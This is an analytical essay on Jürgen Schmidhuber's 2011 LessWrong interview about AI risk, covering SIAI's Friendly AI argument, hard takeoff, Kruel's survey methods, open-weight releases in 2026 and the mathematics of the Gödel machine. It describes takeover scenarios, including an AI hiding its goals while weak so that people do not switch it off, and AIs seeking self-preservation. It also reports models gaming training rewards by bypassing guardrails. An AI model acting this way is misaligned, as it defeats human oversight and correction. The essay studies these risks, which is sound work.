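# Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2011 LessWrong interview on risks from AI

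## The Friendly AI debate and Kruel's survey of researchers

*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* is a short email interview that Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, published on 15 June 2011 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. It contains five questions, mostly brief answers, and some technical material that Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, sent unasked. He thought it likely that within a few decades an AI would improve itself to far beyond human level in hours or days, and that his own research was close to achieving this. He also expected that attempts to allow only "provably friendly" AIs would fail.

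That phrase comes from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit that had been making the case for "Friendly AI" for about a decade, largely through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Kruel donated to it a few times but doubted some of its main arguments.

### SIAI's case

The root idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* opens with a quotation from him. The usual name for the process is recursive self-improvement, meaning that an AI improves its own design, including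 its ability to find further improvements.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of SIAI's position, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) describe two opposing pressures on how fast an AI would improve itself. Every improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but the easy improvements come first and later ones may take more effort. They consider the rate hard to estimate but guess that it would be high. If software is the bottleneck, by the time somebody writes the right program there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also see no reason to treat human intelligence as a ceiling, since humans are only the first species able to build a technological civilization, and possibly the least intelligent one that could.

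A hard takeoff is a rise in an AI's intelligence from about human level to far beyond it within hours or days. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* describes a soft takeoff as one in which the AI improves itself over years or decades. The arguments for a hard takeoff are plausible, but no measurements support them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told Kruel that the rise could be very fast or could be impossible, because even theoretically optimal algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power.

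Such an AI's behavior would depend on its goals. SIAI's writers describe these as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent tries to get the highest score it can. The rule could reward anything, so Yudkowsky and colleagues expect the AI to be indifferent to people rather than malicious. People need energy and matter to stay alive, and an AI with unrelated goals may have other uses for both. It might also behave well while it was weak, because people would switch it off if they discovered its goals. In that case, good behavior in early tests would prove very little.

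SIAI therefore recommended solving the problem of goals before anybody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. A Friendly AI, in SIAI's sense, has goals that are good for humanity and keeps them while it improves itself. SIAI used Gandhi to explain why an AI would keep its goals. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. In the same way, an AI that can foresee the effects of its own rewrites should reject any that would turn it against its present goals. But an AI with bad goals would protect them just as firmly, so SIAI had little hope of correcting them afterwards.

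"Provably" applies here only to what the agent is trying to do. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to guarantee that, but nobody can prove how an agent's dealings with the world will turn out. Inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, cannot establish that it will beat Kasparov, but it might reveal that the program searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. For a self-improving AI, the guarantee would have to survive perhaps a million successive changes to the code. Somebody would also have to get human values into the machine, and Yudkowsky and colleagues thought these values far too complicated for a fixed list of rules. In 2010 they had a research programme but no design.

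Whether one Friendly AI would be enough depends on its rivals. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In this debate the agency is usually an AI. A hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days, makes a singleton more likely because that AI would have no equal. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on the first AI's goals. If takeoff is slow and many groups build their own systems, a single Friendly AI would have much less influence on the outcome.

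### Schmidhuber before the interview

People in this circle already knew Schmidhuber's work. Yudkowsky and colleagues list his Gödel machine among the toy systems from which research on stable goals could start. The Gödel machine is a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

Schmidhuber worked at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland. Most AI researchers knew him for recurrent neural networks, which feed their earlier states back into the computation and so can handle sequences such as speech. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter had published long short-term memory, a recurrent network that can retain information over long stretches of input. He had been interested in self-improving programs even earlier, and he pointed Kruel to a dozen papers on the subject going back to 1987. Since 1990 he had also worked on artificial curiosity. His curious agents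 get a reward for compression progress, which means finding a shorter description of their observations than they had before. This reward leads them to seek out problems they can still learn from.

XiXiDu introduced Schmidhuber to readers as someone who "wants to build an optimal scientist and then retire". The description fits his work, since a machine that chose its own problems out of curiosity and rewrote itself to solve them better would leave little research for its maker to do.

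### Kruel's emails

Kruel sent researchers unsolicited messages to "raise and estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". These aims conflict, because a message that teaches a researcher about the risk may also change the opinion Kruel wanted to measure.

He drafted the mail in public, as a letter to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and asked LessWrong readers to improve it. The first version had at least seven questions, a warning from a standard AI textbook and a paragraph on SIAI's mission. The revisions took out the textbook and the institute and left five questions. Minsky never replied. Schmidhuber answered the same five:

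- What is the probability that badly done AI wipes us out?
- What is the probability that an AI at or below human level modifies itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days?
- Is it important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI?
- How aware of the risks are AI researchers, relative to the ideal level?
- How do these risks compare with other threats to humanity's existence, such as advanced nanotechnology?

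In the template preserved on LessWrong, which dates from later in the series, Kruel writes that he is not a journalist, has no formal academic post and is conducting an informal interview for a community blog. He asks for permission to publish and offers further reading.

By then Kruel had a different set of six questions. In the first, he asked researchers by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AI that would be about equal to people, "or better, perhaps unevenly", in programming, engineering, mathematics and scientific work. He did not ask Schmidhuber this, so the interview gives no date for human-level AI.

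The wording was clumsy because earlier respondents had kept objecting to the phrase "human-level intelligence". The word "friendly" caused worse trouble. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, answered that it was not important to make AI provably friendly, since a machine need not have any emotional stance towards people. SIAI would have agreed about the emotions, but such indifference was what worried it. It is therefore hard to tell from Hayes's answer whether he rejected SIAI's argument. Kruel later asked instead how important it was to research the risks of self-modifying AI before building it.

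An editor on LessWrong's wiki described the series as "unreflective, poorly thought-out" and complained that Kruel had taken no care to avoid provoking disdain for the topic. Kruel replied on LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* page that he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times. The history of the Minsky letter supports this. He also called the questions neutral, which is hard to accept for the early set given Hayes's answer.

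### Who answered, and what the answers are worth

When the Schmidhuber interview came out, most of the people Kruel had written to had not replied. A few had replied but refused publication, and Kruel paraphrased four answers without names. One expert thought the Singularity (the popular name for an intelligence explosion) was unlikely in the foreseeable future and found the people at SIAI thoughtful and highly intelligent but naïve about the nature of human thinking. Another said only that some people held much stronger opinions than current knowledge justified. A third worried that people, who already forget how to read maps because they have GPS, might lose far more by handing AI their more important problems. The fourth took the risks seriously and granted that an AI could in principle take over the world, but thought humanity was much more likely to destroy itself by other means first.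 None of the four gave a probability, at least in Kruel's paraphrase.

A commenter called AlphaOmega asked under the post why anyone should collect such opinions. AlphaOmega guessed that experts in 1960 would have expected human-level AI around 1980, and thought a poll of taxi drivers would probably be more accurate. Another commenter, jmmcd, replied that Kruel was trying to find out what mainstream AI academics think of the risk, and that whether they are right is a separate question. Zetetic defended the forecasts themselves, arguing that estimates should improve as a field learns where its difficulties lie, but would have liked to see data on that.

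The answer from jmmcd is a fair defence of Kruel's stated purpose, but a survey of attitudes needs a sample, and Kruel's was poor. By his own account, he had no well-defined rule for choosing whom to contact. He emailed well-known researchers, people he found through keyword searches and people LessWrong readers suggested, and he published whatever he had permission to publish. Without a count of the emails he sent, the response rate can't be calculated. Researchers who thought the whole subject silly could also easily delete the email, so the published answers may underrepresent their view.

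AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that Kruel interviewed 37 people, starting in 2011 and probably ending in 2012 (Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, says he published until 2013). Twenty of them gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level AI, and the median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Of 27 interviewees whose forecasts had enough detail for a dataset at MIRI, AI Impacts classed ten as AGI researchers, thirteen as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. AGI researchers were a small part of the field in 2011 but more than a third of this group, which probably makes the median dates earlier.

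Other polls from those years suggest that forecasts varied widely depending on who was asked. MIRI reports that participants at a 2011 conference on intelligence in Oxford gave a median of 2050 for a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, fifteen years later than Kruel's group. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41 percent of participants said that machines would never reach that level.

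Carl Shulman, who co-wrote SIAI's 2010 paper, warned Kruel that emails like his might sour researchers on the topic. He also had another reason for distrust. He recalled that in a poll at an earlier AGI conference, the forecasts had peaked within the next few decades, roughly the respondents' working lives, and then dropped off sharply. Shulman suspected that these researchers gave their own approach a good chance and assumed that if it failed, nobody else's would work either. Another commenter, Will Newsome, objected that in his experience the people who look hardest at the AGI literature expect AGI soonest, even when they hope it is far away. That may be so, but people who expect AGI soon are also the most likely to read that literature.

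AI Impacts concludes that most respondents seemed to find extinction implausible. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist, put the probability below 1 percent, and Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." But Kruel had asked for the probability of extinction on the condition that somebody builds a self-modifying AGI without a proof of its safety. Hayes also denied that anyone had ever demonstrated useful self-modification, so his answer may reflect doubt that such an AGI could be built as much as doubt that it would be dangerous.

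Among the interviewees, Legg makes the best comparison with Schmidhuber because he had written his doctoral thesis at IDSIA. He gave Kruel the years 2018, 2028 and 2050. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he still held to the middle date long afterwards, for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He also named AI as his number one risk for the century, and TIME describes him as the leader of DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI. Yet he did not endorse SIAI's order of work. He saw it as a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody can make a thing safe without understanding how it will work. Schmidhuber's objection was different and would stand even if somebody found the proof.

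## The answers of June 2011 and the argument that provable friendliness is doomed

Kruel first asked how likely it was that badly done AI would wipe out humanity. Schmidhuber answered, "Low for the next few months." AlexMennen, a LessWrong reader, called that reassuring. Schmidhuber was probably half joking, but he gave no other estimate, so it is unclear whether he thought extinction was likely over the following decades.

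Kruel's second question was about a hard takeoff, and asked how fast an AI would improve once it was near human level. Schmidhuber called the probability "High for the next few decades", mainly because "some of our own work seems to be almost there". He listed the Gödel machine, universal AI and programs that invent their own problems out of curiosity. He evidently expected a fast rise, but his reason is about how soon such an AI will exist, not how fast it will improve. Even if his work was nearly finished, the machine might still have needed twenty years to get far beyond human level.

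In the comments under XiXiDu's post, Daniel Burfoot wrote that he sometimes used the word "Schmidhubristic" with other AI people, and that Schmidhuber would probably be taken more seriously without such remarks. Kruel also asked Burfoot for estimates. Burfoot put the chance that a human-level AI running on a supercomputer with an internet connection would reach superhuman intelligence at 0.01 percent within hours, 0.1 percent within days and 3 percent within years. He thought that human capability also depends on things like culture, vision and dextrous hands, which more computing power would not provide. He still gave a 40 percent chance of extinction if somebody builds AI badly, so his worry did not depend on a hard takeoff.

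Schmidhuber answered the third question, whether provable friendliness should come before AGI, with a paragraph from one of his papers. It begins, "All attempts at making sure there will be only provably friendly AIs seem doomed."

Kruel asked how AI researchers' awareness of risks from AI compared with the ideal level. Schmidhuber answered, "Some are interested in this, but most don't think it's relevant right now." He did not say whether he thought the majority were wrong.

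In his last answer, Schmidhuber compared AI with other threats to humanity. "I guess AI risks are less predictable", he wrote, which leaves open whether they are larger. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent AI would want. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, are useful for almost any goal, so they are predictable even when the AI's goal is unknown. Schmidhuber's guess may still be right, since none of this gives a date or a probability. But his third answer confidently predicts how AIs with different goals will fare.

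Schmidhuber agreed with much of SIAI's case. He expected a hard takeoff, assumed a very capable AI could have any goal, and thought many of these goals would conflict with human ones. He disagreed with SIAI about the remedy, because he did not believe anyone could stop others from building unfriendly AIs.

### The argument in steps

His paragraph on friendliness makes five claims:

1. Somebody posts the code of a practical self-improving AI.
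2. The code accepts any utility function.
3. Many users give their AIs many different goals, which often conflict at least partly with human ones.
4. Physics and the supply of resources eventually decide which utility functions help their AIs to multiply and dominate.
5. The survivors define in hindsight which values are good, since only survivors promote their values.

The forecast that nobody can keep all AIs friendly depends only on the first three claims. The other two are about who wins and what "good" will then mean, so a reader can accept the forecast and still reject Schmidhuber's view of values.

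Even if the forecast is right, Kruel's question remains unanswered, because some of the people who get the code would presumably want to build a friendly AI and would need to know how. The philosopher David Chalmers starts from a similar expectation but draws a different lesson in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his earlier article. He thinks it is probably inevitable that someone will produce an unconfined AI more intelligent than humans, and says it is presumably better if the first one is benign.

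The interview does not name the paper that Schmidhuber quoted. The closest published match is *Philosophers and Futurists, Catch Up!* (2012), which was one of those 26 commentaries. The passages are nearly identical, except that in the paper the survivors define what is "moral" instead of "good". But in the paper Schmidhuber first says that a Gödel machine does preserve its values, and only then that attempts to have only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed though". The interview omits that concession, so his answer can look like a claim that friendly AI is technically impossible. His actual objection was that even if some people build a friendly AI, others will build something else.

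### Would anybody post the recipe?

A commenter called jimrandomh agreed with the passage but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded that anyone who comes up with such a recipe shouldn't publish it. The commenter suspected that academics find refusing to publish "literally unthinkable", which could be very dangerous.

Kruel offered to email Schmidhuber again if jimrandomh would write the question. In response, Carl Shulman warned against souring researchers on the topic. He thought that a short unsolicited email could convey very little, and that Bostrom's academic book, which he expected the following year, would explore the issues in far more detail. Another commenter, steven0461, feared that Schmidhuber might close his mind to such concerns. They may have been right about the email, but the post contains no reply from Schmidhuber to the most obvious objection to his argument.

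The dispute resumed the next spring in the comments on *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (lukeprog, 2012), a LessWrong post that listed the commentaries on Chalmers's article. Wei Dai remarked that a Gödel machine would surely never do anything as stupid as posting its own recipe on the internet, and asked why humanity could not meet the same minimal standard. He similarly argued that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, would, given the choice, build a machine that served AIXI's goals rather than a second AIXI with its own goals. He said he hoped anyone planning to publish such a recipe would see the comment and think again.

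A commenter called timtyler argued that if one company monopolizes a powerful technology, obtaining and publishing its source code can be self-defence for everybody else. Wei Dai replied that if there is only one self-improving AI and it is Friendly, publishing its code lets other people build unfriendly ones, while if it is unfriendly, the sensible defence is to shut it down by force, and publication achieves nothing. timtyler thought the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI was the wrong one, because the effects of a machine with a programmable utility function depend on the society that uses it, and said that a refusal to share is a reliable sign of bad intentions. Vladimir Nesov answered that not sharing can't signal bad intentions if people expect sharing to kill everyone. timtyler also doubted that secrecy could last, because the technology would go into everyday devices,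 where people could reverse-engineer it, and anybody who tried to keep it on a secure server would be overtaken or would never lead at all.

The AI industry of 2026 offers a partial test. Several companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download, run and alter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open model as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no stronger open model had appeared. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on a broad index of capabilities. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight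 AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the recipe for its training data. Users can alter the finished models but don't have everything they would need to rebuild them.

Companies also have reasons to publish besides academic habit. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organizations host the model, so it can spread far beyond Moonshot's machines and compete with American systems. This is a problem for Wei Dai's comparison because a Gödel machine has one utility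 function, while AI developers are rivals, and one of them can gain from publishing even if humanity as a whole loses.

Governments have so far left this route open. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China's commerce ministry has proposed that developers of frontier models get approval before sharing them internationally. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) found the alarm about this proposal overblown because it provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies.

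The leading American labs, however, keep the weights of their best models private and do not release some models at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and outside release.

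So developers can follow jimrandomh's advice, and timtyler was wrong that a secretive lab could not lead. On the index that Mozilla cites for September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Despite this secrecy, other developers have reached a similar level some months later and published the result, and Schmidhuber's forecast requires only one developer to publish. The evidence is indirect, because no open-weight model is a Gödel machine, but on the whole it favours his forecast.

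Secrecy also doesn't reduce the danger from a lab's own model. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Choosing the goal

Schmidhuber treats choosing a goal as the easy part. A Gödel machine has a place for a utility function, but somebody has to write one. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In a footnote, he adds that this is a claim about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Bostrom expects simple goals, such as calculating digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on an island, to be easier to install than human values.

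If so, the outlook is worse than Schmidhuber suggests, because even well-meaning users who have the code might fail to write down a friendly goal, while a careless user could easily install a simple and dangerous one.

Today's models have no component in which someone could specify a utility function. Developers train them partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and Mills reports that more capable models are better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails to get a higher score. Semafor notes that people who download an open model can adapt it to their needs and remove its guardrails. That is much less precise than specifying exactly what the model will pursue.

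Schmidhuber's users are human, so it is also odd that they so often choose goals that conflict "with those of humans". In the 2012 thread, timtyler observed that people want machine intelligence to help them attain their own goals. On that view, most deliberate conflicts would be between groups of people, each with its own AIs. Conflicts between an AI and humanity in general would come mainly from users who had specified their goals badly.

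### Many AIs or one winner

The commenter loup-vaillant noticed that Schmidhuber seemed to believe in a hard takeoff but not in a singleton. An AI that got far ahead of everyone within days could take over before it had any competitors, and that would seem to be the rational choice unless its utility function gave it a reason to hold back.

David Krueger replied about three years later that this depends partly on how quick the takeoff is. The world is big and power in it is already very unequal, and an AI without physical means might run into many practical problems. The available robots and networks would also matter. Krueger is right that intelligence and power are different things, since a program could become brilliant in a day and still not control any factories.

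Schmidhuber's confidence in a hard takeoff counts against his picture of many competing AIs. The two views are consistent if the code becomes public before anybody runs it, because thousands of people might then start their AIs at about the same time, and none would have much of a lead. But a researcher would normally run a program before posting it, if only to see whether it works, and with a hard takeoff that test run might give that AI a decisive lead. The lags between developers in 2026 raise the same difficulty. A developer who is three months behind has a real chance of catching up if AI improves gradually, but in a hard takeoff the leader will be done long before anybody else publishes.

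It also makes SIAI's aim look less hopeless, since only the first very powerful AI would have to be friendly.

Chalmers makes a related argument that doesn't depend on anyone publishing anything. In another of the 26 commentaries, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would prevent further attempts to build such systems until humanity understood the risks better. Chalmers objects that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it is ready somebody will probably have an ordinary AI one level more intelligent. The same applies to a provably friendly AI if the proof takes much extra work. This seems to me a better reason for Schmidhuber's pessimism than the posted recipe.

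Thomas, a LessWrong reader, mostly agreed with Schmidhuber. Thomas thought that LessWrong and SIAI wanted to delay AI and control it. He did not want a delay, and he sympathized with the wish for control but doubted that it was possible.

Schmidhuber expects physics and resources to favour some utility functions over others, but even if several AIs compete, the differences may be small. Bostrom argues that agents with a wide range of goals have reason to preserve themselves and those goals. This applies as much to an AI that cared about people as to one that cared about paperclips. The AI that cared about people would also have to use some of its resources to keep them alive, and nobody knows how much this would handicap it. A head start or better hardware could easily matter more.

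### Whether survivors decide what is good

Schmidhuber writes of which values are good, "The survivors will define this in hindsight." If he means that only those who are still around can promote their values, he is right, but the same is true after any war. It does not follow that the survivors' values are good. A government that kills its opponents gets to write the schoolbooks, but the killings were still wrong. Schmidhuber puts "good" in quotation marks, so he may have intended only the weaker claim, which gives no reason to care less about which AIs win.

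Bostrom distinguishes power from moral standing. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he warns that a system can fail substantial normative criteria and still strongly influence the world. An AI that turned the planet into paperclips would be a survivor in Schmidhuber's sense, but it might never define "good" because it would only need to count paperclips.

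Someone who denies moral facts could defend Schmidhuber by replying that "good" always means good by somebody's standards. But then the survivors' standards have no special authority either. People deciding today whether to publish a dangerous program can judge the possible outcomes by their own values, and most of them would prefer that humanity survive.

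## The Gödel machine and the claim that self-improving AI was almost there

Schmidhuber's argument about friendliness begins with somebody posting the code of a practical self-improving AI. When he told Kruel that some of his group's work was almost there, he listed the Gödel machine first. He had a detailed mathematical design for it but no practical program.

### How the machine works

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a computer whose initial program has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful ways to rewrite the whole program, including the searcher itself.

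The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers put in at the start. These describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the initial program is, what the designers assume about the environment and what each action costs. They also state the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those it rates as more probable at the outset.
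2. Such a program also writes a candidate rewrite of the machine's code.
3. The machine checks whether the proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that switching to the candidate at a certain moment gives higher utility than carrying on with the present code.
4. If it does, and that moment has not yet passed, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

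Some rewrites could be modest. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8:00 in the evening, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying in, so it changes only that part of its plans. A machine that will run for a hundred years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher as a waste of time.

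### What the theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber calls every accepted rewrite "globally optimal" in the sense given by the target theorem: switching now has higher expected utility than keeping the present code, which would go on looking for other rewrites. The new program may still not be the best possible one. The comparison includes the effects of all further rewrites that the new code will make, so a change that helps today but ruins the machine next year should fail this comparison.

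The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. A robot whose axioms wrongly describe the floor as level could prove that it should run, and then fall down the stairs. Schmidhuber allows for axioms about probabilities, which help with uncertainty, but someone still has to specify them correctly.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove from its axioms in the time it has. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, repeats his earlier view that this should not worry anyone, because where no proof exists humans can't do much either. I think he is wrong about how people improve things. A programmer who replaces a slow routine usually runs the new one a few times, sees that it is faster and keeps it.

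Schmidhuber had used this approach himself in the 1990s, when his group built learners that modified themselves and periodically undid the changes that had not led to faster rewards. He rightly considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the older learners ran on real computers.

### HSEARCH and its constant

The machine needs some way of solving problems before its first rewrite. For this Schmidhuber suggests HSEARCH, an algorithm by Marcus Hutter, who was then a postdoc in his group. A user gives it an exact specification of a problem, such as splitting whole numbers into their prime factors, and it looks for a fast program while already trying to solve the case at hand. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, divides the computer's time among three processes:

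- With 10 percent of the time, the computer goes through all proofs and lists each program that provably solves the problem within a proved time limit.
- With another 10 percent, it calculates those limits for the current input.
- With the remaining 80 percent, it runs the program with the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, and picks the best program again at each doubling.

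Take any program that provably solves the problem, and let t(x) be its proved time limit on input x. HSEARCH then needs at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c

where d and c do not depend on x. The repeated doubling can cost a factor of 4, and since the running program gets only 80 percent of the computer's time, the total is 4 / 0.8 = 5. Hutter could bring this close to 4 by giving that process a larger share, but wrote that he could not reduce it further.

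In the interview, Schmidhuber instead gives a factor of 1 + epsilon, as close to 1 as one likes, and cites Hutter's 2002 paper for the algorithm. That paper does not contain the smaller factor, which Schmidhuber attributes in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* to a personal communication from Hutter. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) still gives a factor of 5.

Either factor is remarkable, as multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers shows. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one, published by Volker Strassen in 1969, takes some multiple of n^2.81. Given only the standard method, and no information that a faster one exists, HSEARCH would come within a factor of 5 of Strassen's running time on large enough tables.

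The problem with "large enough" is the additive constant c, which is mostly the time it takes to reach the right proof and at least doubles with every extra bit of proof length. A 1,000-bit proof is only 125 characters, about one sentence, but there are 2^1000 strings of that length, or about 10^301. Suppose a computer could check one string per step at three trillion steps a second, which is in the range that Schmidhuber compares to a human brain. Checking them all would take more than 10^288 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A proof that a useful program is both correct and fast would probably be much longer. Schmidhuber describes slowdowns typically far above 10^1000, and by Hutter's formula a proof of about 3,300 bits is enough to reach that number.

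Yet Schmidhuber told Kruel that "almost all imaginable problems are big enough to make the additive constant negligible". This is true in the same sense that almost all whole numbers have more than a trillion digits, because only finitely many lie below any given limit and infinitely many lie above it. But with a constant of 10^301 steps, the "rather few small problems" that he sets aside include every problem anyone has ever solved. The slowdown is negligible only for a problem that would take even the best program far more than 10^301 steps, and nobody will ever finish such a problem by any method.

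Manfred, a commenter on XiXiDu's post, made this objection. He wrote that finding the best AI program under a megabyte by brute force means dealing with numbers like 2 to the power of a million, which are so large that it no longer matters whether one is counting seconds or ages of the universe. (A megabyte is eight million bits, so the real number is closer to 2 to the power of eight million.) Carl Shulman replied that Schmidhuber knew this and often talked about it, and probably just liked to present his research "in its sexiest light".

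Shulman was right that Schmidhuber knew constant slowdowns matter. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, written in 2002, Schmidhuber remarked that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final may be only a constant factor slower than the winner, but that this will not comfort him. He added that constants above 2^500 make no sense in this universe and that one may view HSEARCH as an academic exercise. He also admitted in the interview that the slowdown matters for many real-world problems, and joked that this was the only reason not to quit computer science. Still, someone who read only the interview would have got a very misleading idea of how near the technology was.

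Hutter points out that HSEARCH can save its progress through the proofs, so the large constant slows it only the first time it encounters a problem, and that better theorem provers might shrink the constant. The main advantage of Schmidhuber's design is that a Gödel machine can improve its own proof search, which HSEARCH can't. But the machine must find its first useful proof with its initial searcher. Schmidhuber proposed adding helpful theorems as axioms to give it a better start, and ended his paper by asking which ones.

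### Would it keep its values?

By design, a Gödel machine may change its utility function only after proving that the change is good according to the present one, so it should reject a new function that simply promises enormous rewards. This is the mathematical version of SIAI's example of Gandhi refusing the pill.

But the rule may also prevent the machine from improving. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, and described what they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a machine could replace itself with a slightly faster version that also acts only on proofs. To show that the new version will act well, the old one must show that whatever the new one proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the old machine must show that everything provable from its own axioms is true.

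This is logically impossible, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Under Löb's theorem, which is stricter, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can already prove the statement itself. A machine that took its own reliability as an axiom could therefore prove anything, including that a bad rewrite of its own code is a good one.

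Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, applied this to Gödel machines. A machine could switch to a successor with weaker axioms, but a machine that starts seven levels up can do this only seven times. For a related kind of agent, they sketched a way to allow unlimited rewrites by restricting the statements the agent must trust. This approach fails for a Gödel machine, which compares every rewrite with remaining a Gödel machine. It can't show that the rewrite is better, because it can't rule out that its present axioms are inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine might reach the best possible action through a lucky "proof".

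Trusting successors more freely causes a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with a machine whose goal is to have a button pressed at any time. The machine concludes that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have proof that the button will get pressed anyway. So it waits, its later self waits for the same reason, and the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox, and they report that a system using probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same problem.

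The Löbian obstacle is the less worrying failure for safety. A machine that can't prove a successor reliable stays as it is and keeps its values. It may still be able to make some rewrites. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever gives the greatest possible reward and the machine's long preparations give none, so pressing now is better no matter what the old program would have proved later. But getting far beyond human level would take many rewrites that depend on what later versions will prove.

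### The dispute about timing

In the thread under XiXiDu's post, Shulman replied to Daniel Burfoot's "Schmidhubristic" jibe that readers should presumably be glad of such remarks, since they help in weighing Schmidhuber's claims. Shulman already suspected AGI researchers of overrating their own approaches, and he offered another explanation for the early dates they predict for AI. If researchers think a technique takes some decades to mature, and consider only techniques they already know, they will expect AI either within a few decades or not for a very long time.

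Will Newsome did not have the impression that this bias strongly affected Schmidhuber or Legg. That is hard to accept for Schmidhuber, because the main reason he gave for his high probability was his own work. Chalmers made a simpler objection in his 2012 reply to commentators: implementation lags far behind theory. Nobody can use the theory to estimate how long the remaining work will take, because its guarantees hold equally well for a machine that would need longer than the age of the universe.

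Burfoot's own forecast was much later. He gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2050, 50 percent by 2150 and 80 percent by 2300. He assumed that AI needed three to seven more "fundamental innovations", meaning discoveries on the scale of information theory, and that one came every 25 years. That would take 75 to 175 years, or until 2086 to 2186 if counted from 2011. His dates of 2050 and 2150 fit only if he started counting in about 1975, so he may have included an innovation or two that had already happened. The 2300 date does follow from the 2150 one, because he assumed a slower rate of one innovation every 50 years after 2150, and three more would bring the total to ten.

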